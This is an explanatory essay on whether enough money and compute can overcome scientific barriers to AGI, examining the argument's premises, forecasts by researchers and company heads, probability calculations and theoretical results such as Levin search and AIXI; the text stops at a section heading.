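# Can enough money and compute overcome any scientific barrier? The argument and its use in debates about AGI timelines

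## The argument and the terms it uses

Debates about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive often include an exchange like this one. A sceptic points out that today's AI models cannot learn continually from experience, so they gain nothing lasting from the work they do after they are trained and released. The sceptic concludes that AGI is a long way off. Someone replies, without naming a method, that companies will solve the problem soon because they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. The reply relies on a general claim, the resource argument: enough money and computing power will overcome any scientific barrier, so a particular barrier is no reason to expect AGI later.

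Other barriers besides continual learning draw this reply. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), the blogger TsviBT listed other things that people say are all AGI still needs, including memory, learning over long time horizons, and self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself.

### Basic terms

AGI means AI that can do about everything a capable person can do with their mind, but definitions vary a good deal. Some forecasters mean a system that matches people at most knowledge work. TsviBT means a system that changes the world on a large scale the way humanity did, by getting better at working things out and then using the results to build powerful things. Others use the term without defining it. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra and its president welcomed the world to the "AGI era", Buck (2026) complained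 in *Money for nothing*, a humorous column, that nobody selling AGI would define it. The definition affects which barriers count. A model that cannot learn on the job might meet a definition based on tasks that take a day but fail one based on jobs that take a year to master.

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, usually a probability for each period or a median date. A timeline sceptic thinks the near-term forecasts are too early, whether or not they think AGI is possible.

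Compute is computing power. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or in chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. Training compute is the compute used to train one model. Research compute is the compute a company uses for experiments to find better methods. Most of these experiments are much smaller than a model's final training run. Companies also need a great deal of compute to run finished models for customers, so not all of a new data centre's compute goes to research.

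Algorithmic progress means better methods, which reach the same capability with less compute or make new capabilities possible. These gains multiply those from hardware. If a company uses four times as much training compute as last year, and its new methods need a third as much compute for the same result, the combined effect is the same as using twelve times as much compute with last year's methods.

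Most of the money goes into data centres, chips and other infrastructure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put five companies' capital spending on these in 2026 at up to $828 billion. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet as much as $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta as much as $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, as much as $88 billion. The total is not far below the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defence in a year.

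### Four premises

Someone who uses the resource argument to dismiss a barrier relies on four premises:

1. Possibility: the barrier can be removed in principle.
2. Resources: the money and compute going into AI are large and growing.
3. Conversion: those resources produce progress on this particular barrier.
4. Speed: they produce it fast enough to matter for the date of AGI.

The usual argument that AGI is possible starts from the human brain. The brain is a physical object that has general intelligence and keeps learning for decades, so no law of nature forbids a machine that does the same. This does not settle whether a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots, trained at first to predict text) could become such a machine or whether a quite different design would be needed.

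People support the resources premise by pointing to the size and growth of spending. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta alone expect to spend more than $720 billion in 2026, roughly three times what they spent two years earlier, with most of it going to AI, according to New York Times figures in International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026).

The conversion premise holds only if some of the money leads, directly or indirectly, to progress on the specific barrier in question. If that barrier is continual learning, for example, a company can triple its spending on data centres and improve its models at many things without getting any closer to solving it.

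The speed premise is about how quickly the barrier falls. Let T be the number of years until it falls, and let H be the number of years in the disputed forecast, say five. The possibility, resources and conversion premises support the claim that T is finite, meaning that the barrier falls eventually. Timeline sceptics often grant that much. TsviBT called it obvious that AGI is somehow feasible, because evolution produced general intelligence, and still put the median date at around 2075. To dismiss such a sceptic, one has to show that T is probably smaller than H, which requires the speed premise.

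If several barriers remain, AGI can't be built until researchers have overcome all of them. The delay is the longest single T if teams can work on the barriers in parallel, and the sum of the Ts if researchers must solve each barrier before starting on the next. Three barriers that take four years each would delay AGI by four years if solved in parallel and by twelve if solved in sequence.

A sceptic who argues that AGI is far off because "models cannot do this" also assumes that the barrier will take a long time to remove. Scott Alexander made this point in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) about people who hold that AGI is too distant to worry about because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander wrote that even if AGI does need a new paradigm, this conclusion does not follow until someone has said how much of a new paradigm AGI requires.

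### Strong, probabilistic and conditional versions

Some people make a strong version of the argument, that enough money and compute will overcome any barrier. Windows Central's *AI safety researcher says it's no longer a question of how long* reports an interview in which the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy came close to this view, saying that someone with enough money to buy enough compute could build AGI today. Anyone who accepts the strong version can ignore the details of a barrier, since enough money and compute would overcome it regardless. A single barrier that no amount of money and compute could overcome would refute the strong version.

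The probabilistic version relies on the track record. Most of the barriers that critics named have fallen, so one should expect the current one to fall too. Difficult scientific reasoning is a typical example. In 2023 the leading language models did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. By the end of 2024, companies had trained models to reason step by step, and these did about as well as people with doctorates in the relevant field. If eight of ten barriers that critics once named had fallen within three years, a forecaster who knew nothing else would give the next one about an 80 percent chance of falling within three years. That estimate applies to a single barrier. If AGI requires three barriers to fall, each with an independent 80 percent chance, the chance that all three fall in time is about 51 percent. A sceptic can also accept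 this method and give reasons to think that the current barrier is unlike those that fell.

In the conditional version, the chance of AGI in a given year depends on how fast spending is growing. It is fairly high while resources are growing fast and lower once growth slows. The researcher Carl Shulman, whom TsviBT quotes, reasons this way. Nobody knows how much of each input AGI requires, but the industry is moving through the range of possible amounts much faster than in most of the history of AI.

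For example, suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs somewhere between today's training compute and a trillion times as much, and spreads the probability evenly over those twelve factors of ten. If compute grows fourfold a year, each year covers 0.6 of a factor of ten, or 5 percent of the range. If growth slows to 50 percent a year, each year covers about 0.18 of a factor of ten, or 1.5 percent of the range. The chance of reaching AGI in a given year falls by more than two thirds, even though compute is still growing.

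On the conditional version, the forecast for AGI depends heavily on how long the growth lasts. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. But in a Bank of America survey from November 2026, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Someone who holds the conditional version and sees spending level off before AGI arrives should move their forecast later.

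### Five ways money can act

The conversion premise can be true by several routes, and people who rely on it seldom say which they have in mind.

The simplest way to use money and compute is to scale a known method. A company takes a training procedure that already works and repeats it with a larger model, more data and more compute. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict how far a model's error will fall as these inputs grow, so the company can roughly estimate the improvement before paying for it.

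A company can also spend money on hiring researchers. If it decided that continual learning was the main obstacle to AGI, it could recruit people from machine learning, neuroscience and mathematics to work on the problem. Some proponents accept that most of this effort would be wasted, but argue that investors would fund it anyway because the potential payoff is so large.

With more research compute, the same people can run more experiments. A team that can run only one trial at a time must choose among its ideas for a new learning rule and wait for each result. If it can run a hundred at once, it can also test the unlikely ideas, and test them on larger models, where methods that work on a small scale sometimes fail.

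Investors can pay for rival methods, so progress does not depend on one approach being right. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from October 2026, Sutton estimates that language models are about a quarter of intelligence. If Sutton is right, a company that only enlarges its language models will not achieve the rest of intelligence, but an investor who backs both approaches would still have a stake in the one that works.

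The last route is to automate research. Companies already use AI models to write code and run experiments, and may later use them to propose ideas too. Progress can compound, since a better model helps build the next one, but some parts of research may speed up much more than others. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large experiments within a few years. Lambert thinks this will make experiments far easier to run and good ideas more valuable relative to good execution.

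### Five kinds of barrier

Barriers differ in what is missing.

- Compute. Researchers know what to do but lack the machines. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave an example when asked why the company had not ordered $10 trillion of compute for mid-2027. That much does not exist and nobody can produce it in time, Amodei said in an interview covered by Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*.
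- Data. The method works, but there are too few examples to learn from. A translation program needs text, and some languages have hardly any writing.
- Ideas. Nobody yet knows what to build. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. Langley's aircraft fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights had understood that a pilot must keep correcting an unstable machine, as a cyclist does, and they flew. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence* (2026) tells the story.
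- Calendar time. Some steps take as long as they take. The same column gives the example of cancer research, which depends on experiments in living bodies that take years to respond.
- Impossibility. No solution exists. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program and input, whether that program will ever stop running. A larger computer makes no difference to the proof.

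It is often unclear which kind a barrier belongs to. Continual learning is an example. People learn continually, so it is hard to argue that it is impossible for every physical system. The barrier might be a shortage of compute, if a company knows how to update a model for each customer but finds it too expensive to store and run millions of different copies. It might be a shortage of data, since few records exist of a person learning a job from the first day to mastery. Calendar time could matter too, if the only way to test whether a model learns over a year of work is to let it work for a year.

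Informed people also disagree about whether new ideas are needed. One known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sequoia Capital reports that Sutton considers it "totally curable" with the ideas behind an existing algorithm. TsviBT thought in 2023 that more was missing, and wrote that a language model trained indefinitely in the usual way would still not pick up new analogies and form new concepts as quickly as people do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) inferred from companies' spending that models were not about to learn skills on the job by themselves. The companies were paying for special training environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or Excel, which would be pointless if models could soon learn them on the job.

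## How the argument is used against people who expect AGI later

### An army of researchers

In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, posted on the forum LessWrong early in 2025, Rafael Harth gave a technical reason to expect AGI later. Harth (2025) named sequential reasoning, in which every step depends on the one before, as the barrier. Harth argued that language models are good at producing thoughts but have no specialised part for judging them, so one bad step can ruin a long chain. Harth guessed that the best models of the time could manage four steps in a row, and argued that AGI would have to outdo what a clever person can work out in ten years. Even if progress stayed smooth, Harth expected reaching that level to take more than ten years, perhaps fifteen.

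In the comments under Harth's post, one participant suggested a way to estimate the delay, without endorsing it. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrived in 2017, 61 years after AI research began in 1956, so an equally deep insight might take another 61 years. A commenter replied that calendar time is the wrong measure when effort is growing so fast, because within a couple of years AI investment would match or exceed everything ever invested in the field. The commenter added that if anyone identified a plausible main bottleneck, companies would simply "hire an army of researchers" in every relevant field, including mathematics, neurobiology and philosophy.

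The commenter relies mostly on the resources and speed premises. If insights arrived in proportion to money spent, two years of the new spending could produce as many insights as the previous 61 years did. The commenter offers much less support for the conversion premise, conceding that a lot of the money would go to physical infrastructure and assuming that someone would identify the bottleneck.

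Harth and the other participants disagreed about what the bottleneck was. Harth thought the brain has a lot of specialised machinery for judging thoughts. Another participant thought the cortex is mostly uniform and needs little special design to do this. Both called the question a crux, and the size of the budget is not evidence for either view. If Harth is right, the large group of researchers has a hard design problem to solve. If the other participant is right, larger versions of existing networks might be enough.

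### A price instead of a date

In late 2024, when news reports said that leading AI companies were running short of good training data, Roman Yampolskiy said that enough money could already buy AGI. According to Windows Central, he proposed asking "how much until AGI?" instead of how long, and answered that it would take an insane amount of money, enough to buy all the compute in the world.

Yampolskiy treats every barrier as a shortage of compute, so the conversion premise holds automatically. The speed premise still doesn't follow, because AGI is delayed for as long as nobody can pay for it. Suppose AGI would cost $1,000 trillion with today's chips and methods, and the richest buyer can raise $1 trillion. The buyer waits three years if the price falls tenfold a year, or ten years if it halves each year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly had a plan to build 36 chip factories and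 additional data centres, which would take $7 trillion and "many years", though an OpenAI spokesman denied that the company had immediate plans on that scale.

### Amodei's seven factors

Dario Amodei has a more detailed view of what money has to buy. Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, an interview from early 2026, asked what AI companies are now scaling. Amodei answered with the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, which Amodei first wrote down in 2017. It holds that clever new techniques matter little and that progress depends on seven things:

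1. raw compute;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality and breadth of the data;
4. how long the model trains;
5. an objective, meaning the score that training tries to improve, that keeps working at a very large scale;
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside a large network stable during training.

Only one of the seven is raw compute, although longer training uses more of it. A company can buy chips and still lack data on a job that nobody records, or a way to score the work.

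Amodei put 90 percent on having a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take one to three. He attributed about half of the remaining 10 percent to disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the rest to doubts about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He expected skills from verifiable tasks to carry over to these and said this was already happening, but allowed that they might not carry over fully.

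Patel then raised continual learning. A human video editor spends months learning what Patel and the audience like, and Patel asked when a model could do the same. Amodei gave two answers. The first was that AI may not need this ability. Models already have far more knowledge than any person, and they can learn temporarily from the text they are given, up to about a million words, which would take a person days or weeks to read. This answer is that continual learning may not be a barrier, so it doesn't depend on the resource argument.

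Amodei's other answer was that there is a good chance of solving continual learning "in the next year or two". This answer did rely on the conversion and speed premises, but Amodei also named a method, letting models take in much longer texts, and called it an engineering problem. Patel objected that the usual length had grown from about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had changed little over the next two years, and that users report worse results on very long texts. Engineers can investigate that objection, unlike a reply that mentions only the budget.

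### Alexander's estimate

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, Scott Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that AGI needs a breakthrough as big as the transformer. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years so far will probably last about T years more.

The rule treats today as a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. If T years have passed since the last one, the next comes within t years only if the whole gap is no longer than T + t, which means at least a fraction T/(T + t) of it has passed. Every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the chance of a breakthrough within t years is 1 − T/(T + t), which equals t/(T + t).

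The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally big breakthrough is 25 percent (3/12) within three years and 50 percent (9/18) within nine. For a breakthrough as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 25 percent within about five years and 50 percent within sixteen. Alexander concludes that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm still can't dismiss the possibility that it arrives by the early 2030s.

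The calculation supports that conclusion, but it also shows why a barrier should move a forecast later. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that AGI needs a breakthrough as big as the transformer, and gives AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving within five years if it needs no breakthrough. The chance of such a breakthrough within five years is 5/14, or 36 percent. Even if AGI followed the breakthrough immediately, the overall chance of AGI within five years would be the average of 60 and 36 percent, or 48 percent.

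The result also depends heavily on which past breakthrough one takes as the model. These are five from Alexander's list, with the formula applied to each:

| Last comparable breakthrough | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
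| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 56% |
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |

Alexander uses 2010 and 2017 because well-known sceptics think the field went wrong around then. Yann LeCun expects that the first AGIs may use deep learning but not language models, and Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Using those dates is a fair way to answer them, but every item on the list is a step towards today's language models, and the missing idea may belong to a different line of research with a different history. If researchers have worked on a problem since 1990 without solving it, T is 36 and the chance of a solution within five years is 12 percent. The formula also gives the chance of any breakthrough of a certain size, and the next one might do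 nothing for continual learning.

Alexander considers the objection that the remaining problems are harder because researchers solved the easy ones first. He replies that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. Because the number of AI researchers is growing unusually fast, and AI will soon help them, he expects the next breakthrough to come sooner than Lindy's law predicts.

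The dates on Alexander's list are weak evidence for constant gaps. Modern deep learning came 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron, and the transformer came seven years after that. Someone who applied the formula in 1976 would have put a 50 percent chance on a breakthrough by 1985, but would have waited until 2010. The formula gives a wait that long about a one in five chance, so the example shows how long the wait can be without refuting the formula. Growth in the number of researchers may well shorten the next gap, but the size of the effect depends on how quickly the problems get harder, which Alexander doesn't estimate.

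Near the end of the post, Alexander makes a bolder prediction that if language models stop improving with scale, there will be "a few months of confusion" while companies try the new methods they already have, and then scaling will resume. This depends on the conversion and speed premises, and on one of those methods working. If one does, months may be enough to find it and scale it up. If nobody has thought of a working method yet, Alexander's formula applies, which gives a median wait of nine years for an advance as big as the transformer.

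### The sceptics' best case

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company SSI, doubts that the useful ideas already exist. In Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, he said there are now more companies than ideas "by quite a bit". He divides recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. Companies saw scaling as a low-risk investment because more compute and data would reliably produce a better model, whereas research might produce nothing. Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what AI can do, and expects a return to research, now with much bigger computers.

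Sutskever's evidence is that some of the most important experiments used little compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, was trained on two graphics chips. The experiments in the transformer paper used at most 64 chips, which Sutskever equates to about two of today's. If so little compute was enough to demonstrate those ideas, a shortage of compute is probably not holding up the next one.

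Patel pointed out that people were convinced by the transformer only as researchers tested it at larger scales, and asked how a company with fifty ideas could tell which was the next transformer without a lot of compute. Sutskever answered that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others. The two points are compatible, because compute can help researchers sort ideas faster even when it does little to produce them. Sutskever expects current methods to "peter out" before they reach AI that learns as well as a person, and forecasts such AI in 5 to 20 years.

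People who use the resource argument often cite Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argued that general methods that make use of growing compute keep beating methods built on human expertise. Amodei calls the Big Blob of Compute basically the same hypothesis. Sutton's position is awkward for them because he thinks language models are a dead end. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel summarizes Sutton's view that language models can't learn on the job, so continual learning will need a new architecture however far companies scale the models. Sutton's two views are consistent, because a company may be scaling the wrong method even if the winning one will improve with compute.

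When Patel put a version of Sutton's objection to Amodei, Amodei agreed it is puzzling that models read trillions of words in training and people don't, but guessed that this doesn't matter. He pointed to GPT-1, an early OpenAI model that trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Amodei expects the same to happen as companies train models on a wider range of tasks. This answers the worry that models learn only narrow skills, but it leaves open whether they will ever learn a new job from as little experience as a person needs.

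In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who blogs as TsviBT, asked the AI researcher Abram Demski how he reached a 60 percent chance of AGI within five years. Benson-Tilsen says many people observe that AI keeps doing new tasks and infer that current research will soon produce AI that is good at truly novel work. He says they don't explain what justifies this inference, and he asks proponents to do so.

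Benson-Tilsen thinks general intelligence probably takes several new algorithmic ideas, the kind most researchers never have and a lucky one has once in a lifetime, and that ten times as much free time won't produce ten times as many. Benson-Tilsen also thinks the big AI companies are mostly not looking for such ideas, so speeding up their work threefold would do little. This argument directly challenges the conversion premise, and if it is right, the size of AI budgets is weak evidence of when AGI will come.

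Demski replied that the companies changed course when a method ran into limits, first in 2022, when they began training chatbots on human feedback, and again in 2024, when they began training models to reason. Another participant in an earlier live debate had compared this to whack-a-mole, in which researchers fix one shortcoming and another appears. Demski answered that capabilities researchers get unlimited retries, and that AI only has to become good enough to speed up the research. Unlimited retries make eventual success more likely, but they don't limit how many shortcomings there are or how long each takes to fix, so Demski's short forecast depends mostly on AI speeding up the research.

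In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) accuses proponents of the argument of dismissing problems. Bouchard points out that AI can't learn from video nearly as well as from text, despite years of research. Bouchard accepts that researchers will solve this eventually, but argues that anyone who assumes each sub-problem will be solved on schedule might as well assume that AGI will arrive in any year they like, such as 2029.

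Bouchard's best example of what money can't easily buy is experience. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard estimates that this is over 2,500 times what a professional player needs, even using a deliberately generous figure for human practice. A company can pay for that much practice in a game because the game runs on a computer. It can't do so for psychotherapy, where nearly all sessions go unrecorded for privacy reasons, or for private business negotiations.

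The criticism that the argument would justify any date applies to the strong version, which contains no rate of progress, but not to Alexander's calculation, which gives 25 percent in three years and couldn't equally well give 90 percent. A proponent can answer Bouchard's objection by saying how fast people overcame similar barriers and why this one is similar.

### Whether any result could refute it

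Someone who holds the strong version of the argument can credit money whenever a barrier is overcome, and can explain away every failure by saying that not enough has been spent yet. Because nobody has said how much is enough, no result counts against the claim.

Repeatedly postponing a predicted date creates the same problem. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that Elon Musk had said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. The commenter suspected that the heads of AI companies were doing something similar with AI breakthroughs.

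Some people who expect AGI soon have answered by naming results that would change their minds. In the discussion of Harth's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt chose software tasks that take good engineers eight hours. Greenblatt expected AI to succeed at 70 percent of them within three to five years if timelines are short, and promised to move to a later forecast if it didn't. If AI was still far from that level and the trend pointed to N years until it could do 64-hour tasks, Greenblatt's median for AGI would be about 3N years away. AI agents now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so the 70 percent forecast is holding up well.

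Demski expects that if superintelligence (AI that is better than people at almost everything) hasn't arrived by 2030, the yearly chance of it arriving will then fall sharply, because investment can't keep growing at its current rate. Harth thought two to three years might be enough to test the rival view that sequential reasoning is a single trick, and that once models had learned it, they could extend it from four steps to a thousand.

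These tests measure how fast AI improves. They don't show that money caused the improvement, or that more money would remove some other barrier. A test of the resource argument would need a specific barrier, an amount of spending and a deadline. Amodei's prediction about continual learning comes closest because it has a specific barrier and a deadline of early 2028, but it includes no estimate of what the solution will cost.

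### Why people find the reply appealing

Nobody seems to have measured how often people use the resource argument, or what share of those who expect AGI soon rely on it. The examples above show that forum commenters, researchers and company heads use it, but not how common it is. The reasons for its appeal are also partly guesswork.

People probably use the argument partly because it takes no technical knowledge. The LessWrong commenter's reply to Harth would work just as well with continual learning, learning from video or any other problem in place of sequential reasoning. This is clear from the text, but it is conjecture that people choose the argument because it saves them from studying the problem.

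Spending is also much easier to see than a missing idea, because companies announce their budgets and journalists add them up, while nobody can count the ideas a company still lacks. How this affects what people believe is again conjecture. Sutskever said that companies prefer scaling to research because the returns from scaling are more predictable, but that is evidence about how companies invest, not about why other people find the argument convincing.

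The influence of past successes is supported by better evidence, because some people cite them as their reason. Demski wrote that the release of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was a reason to think that companies could innovate when their existing methods stopped producing gains. It is reasonable to learn from such successes, but they can mislead people who forget the barriers that haven't been overcome, such as the continual learning problem that started the argument.

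Some speakers also have money at stake. Amodei's and Altman's companies need investors and customers who believe that AI will keep improving. This interest is documented, but it doesn't show that either man is insincere, and the same suspicion applies to sceptics. Sutskever's company, for example, raised $3 billion on the view that AI needs new ideas. Yampolskiy seems unlikely to be promoting an investment, since he puts the chance that AI will end humanity at 99.999999 percent.

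Even people who expect AGI within a few years can't commit unlimited money to it, and Amodei has spent more cautiously than the argument would suggest. Patel asked him why Anthropic didn't buy far more compute if it expected a "country of geniuses" so soon. Amodei replied that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and might in principle reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if the company bought $1 trillion of compute a year on that assumption and revenue was only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

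### The sceptic's mirror error

Some sceptics make the opposite mistake and treat an unsolved problem as a known long delay. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than 0.1 percent, but writes in a footnote about learning from video that "we have no idea when it will be solved". Someone who has no idea when a problem will be solved can't be 99.9 percent sure that it will remain unsolved for seven more years. Under Alexander's formula, a 0.1 percent chance of a breakthrough within seven years implies that the problem has already gone about 7,000 years without one.

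Bouchard could defend a very low probability by pointing to the number of unsolved problems. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, also from 2025, lists six: hierarchical planning (breaking a task into nested smaller tasks), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. If each had a 32 percent chance of being solved by 2032, independently of the others, the chance that all six would be solved by then would be about 0.1 percent.

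But the six problems are probably not independent. A system that generalised as well as people do would need fewer examples and make fewer mistakes in unfamiliar situations, so one discovery could solve several of the problems at once. If a single discovery with a 32 percent chance solved all six, the chance of solving them all would be roughly 300 times as high as if they were independent.

Other sceptics avoid this overconfidence. Benson-Tilsen gives the current work of the big AI companies less than a 4 percent chance of leading to AGI by 2030, but says the chance is obviously above 0.1 percent. One commenter who argued with Bouchard thinks AGI is probably about 25 years away, but still found Bouchard's certainty indefensible.

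Bouchard's post also shows how quickly a barrier can be overcome. Bouchard wrote in November 2025 that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, and doubted that a millionfold increase in scale would change this. Within a year, AI models had proved open mathematical conjectures.

Sceptics who expect progress to level off can make a similar mistake with trends. Random Chaos' *Why 'all exponentials become sigmoids' is a weak argument against AI scaling* summarises another post in which Alexander collects forecasts that predicted the end of a trend too early. Official forecasts of solar power fell short of actual installations year after year. One paper fitted a levelling-off curve to measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, just before the next model came out. Every such trend must end at some point, but a forecaster can't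 work out when from that fact alone.

Bouchard acknowledges in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* that someone who sees little recent progress on the six problems could extend that trend and conclude that solving any of them will take centuries. Bouchard considers this no more sensible than extending a vague impression of rapid progress, and says that beyond the next five to ten years it is impossible to tell whether AGI is 30 years away or 120.

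## What theory predicts when computing power or research spending grows

The strong version of the resource argument is easiest to examine by supposing that computing power is free and unlimited. Computer scientists have proved a good deal about what would then be possible. Economists have studied the more realistic case, in which research inputs grow but stay finite.

### Trying every program

With unlimited compute, one simple procedure finds an answer to any problem that some program can solve, as long as a computer can check the answers. According to Chedid's *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), Leonid Levin published this procedure in 1973. Factoring is a typical problem of this kind, because finding two factors of a large number is hard but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them.

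Levin's search runs every possible program at once. A program l bits long gets 2^−l of the computing time, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The search checks each answer a program produces and stops at the first correct one. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) states that if some program of length l would find and check the answer in t steps, the search takes at most 2^l × t steps. Nobody has to know which program that is or why it works, so unlimited compute could entirely replace ideas for problems whose answers can be checked this way.

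The factor 2^l makes this hopeless for most purposes. A 200-bit program is only 25 characters long, but there are 2^200 such programs, or about 10^60. If each trial took a single operation, 10^26 operations would cover programs of up to about 86 bits. A thousand times as many operations would add only ten bits, because 2^10 is 1,024. If compute grew fourfold every year, the search would gain two bits a year and reach 200 bits after 57 years. A short but useful program of 1,000 characters has 8,000 bits.

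An idea can help far more than a larger budget can. If someone works out 100 of the program's 200 bits in advance, 2^100 programs, or about 10^30, are left to try. This helps as much as multiplying the budget by 10^30.

Real research is never a completely blind search. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models the search for hypotheses as prediction over a vast space of combinations, where scientists use theory or intuition, and increasingly AI, to choose what to test. Training a neural network is also a guided search, since each step changes the network's internal numbers in a direction that reduces its error. Training would be impossible without that guidance. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) considers a model with 10 trillion of these numbers, each a single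 bit. Just storing every possible version would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

A company can use compute to test more candidates or to get better at choosing them. Blindly testing more candidates gains almost nothing on a hard problem. How much a company gains from choosing better depends on the problem, and Levin's theorem doesn't cover this.

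Levin's method also requires that proposed solutions be quick to check. Hutter describes a procedure for problems where they aren't, as long as someone can define exactly what counts as a solution. It goes through all possible mathematical proofs, looking for proofs that some program solves the problem within a certain time, and runs the fastest program it has found so far. For example, the standard method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about 2n^3 steps, and a cleverer one takes some constant times n^2.81. Given only the standard method as a definition, Hutter's procedure would eventually find the cleverer one and use it. For large enough tables, it would take at most about five times as long as the best method with a provable time limit, even if no human had discovered that method.

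"Large enough" can mean very large, because the procedure first spends a fixed amount of time finding the proof, and this time grows exponentially with the proof's length. Hutter calls the bounds on these constants "tremendous" and adds that the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. Many of the barriers in debates about AGI are poorly specified. For example, "learn a new job as well as a person does" has no formal definition, and the obvious test takes months.

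### An ideal agent

Levin's search needs someone to pose the problem. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) describes an agent, AIXI, that would work out what to do in any environment a computer could simulate. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. To choose an action, it considers every program that could be generating its experience, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under that weighting.

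Suppose the rewards so far have been 1, 0, 1, 0. A short program that alternates forever fits them, and so does a longer one that alternates for four steps and then gives only 0s. AIXI gives the short program more weight but still gives the longer one some weight.

The prediction method that AIXI builds on needs very little data to learn. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a proof that if a predictor that already knew the true probabilities would make E mistakes, this method makes at most E plus a constant times √E. If E is 100, the method makes at most 100 mistakes plus 10 times the constant.

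No computer, however large, can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter proved that in general no program can even eventually reach AIXI's choice by repeatedly revising its own. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and no program can always recognise a tie. An agent that accepts slightly less than the best possible reward avoids this problem. A program can approximate that agent through repeated revision, but nobody could tell when it had reached its final answer. Hutter also designed a limited version of AIXI that does at least as well as any agent whose program has l bits and takes t steps per cycle. It needs about t × 2^l steps per cycle, and for 200-bit programs 2^l is again about 10^60.

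AIXI also shows that compute has limits even in theory. Someone has to supply the agent's reward, and the agent has to act and then wait for the result. If a drug takes five years to affect a disease, AIXI could choose the most informative trial, but it couldn't learn the result early unless its existing observations already implied it.

Some problems would remain unsolved on any budget. The standard example is Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H always answered correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that it won't. H would be wrong about D, so no such H can exist, however fast the computer.

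Undecidability refutes the strong version of the resource argument if "any barrier" is meant literally, but it doesn't support scepticism about AGI timelines. AGI only has to do what people can do, and as far as anyone knows, people can't solve the halting problem in general either. A sceptic needs a barrier that human brains can overcome and machines can't.

### Rerunning evolution

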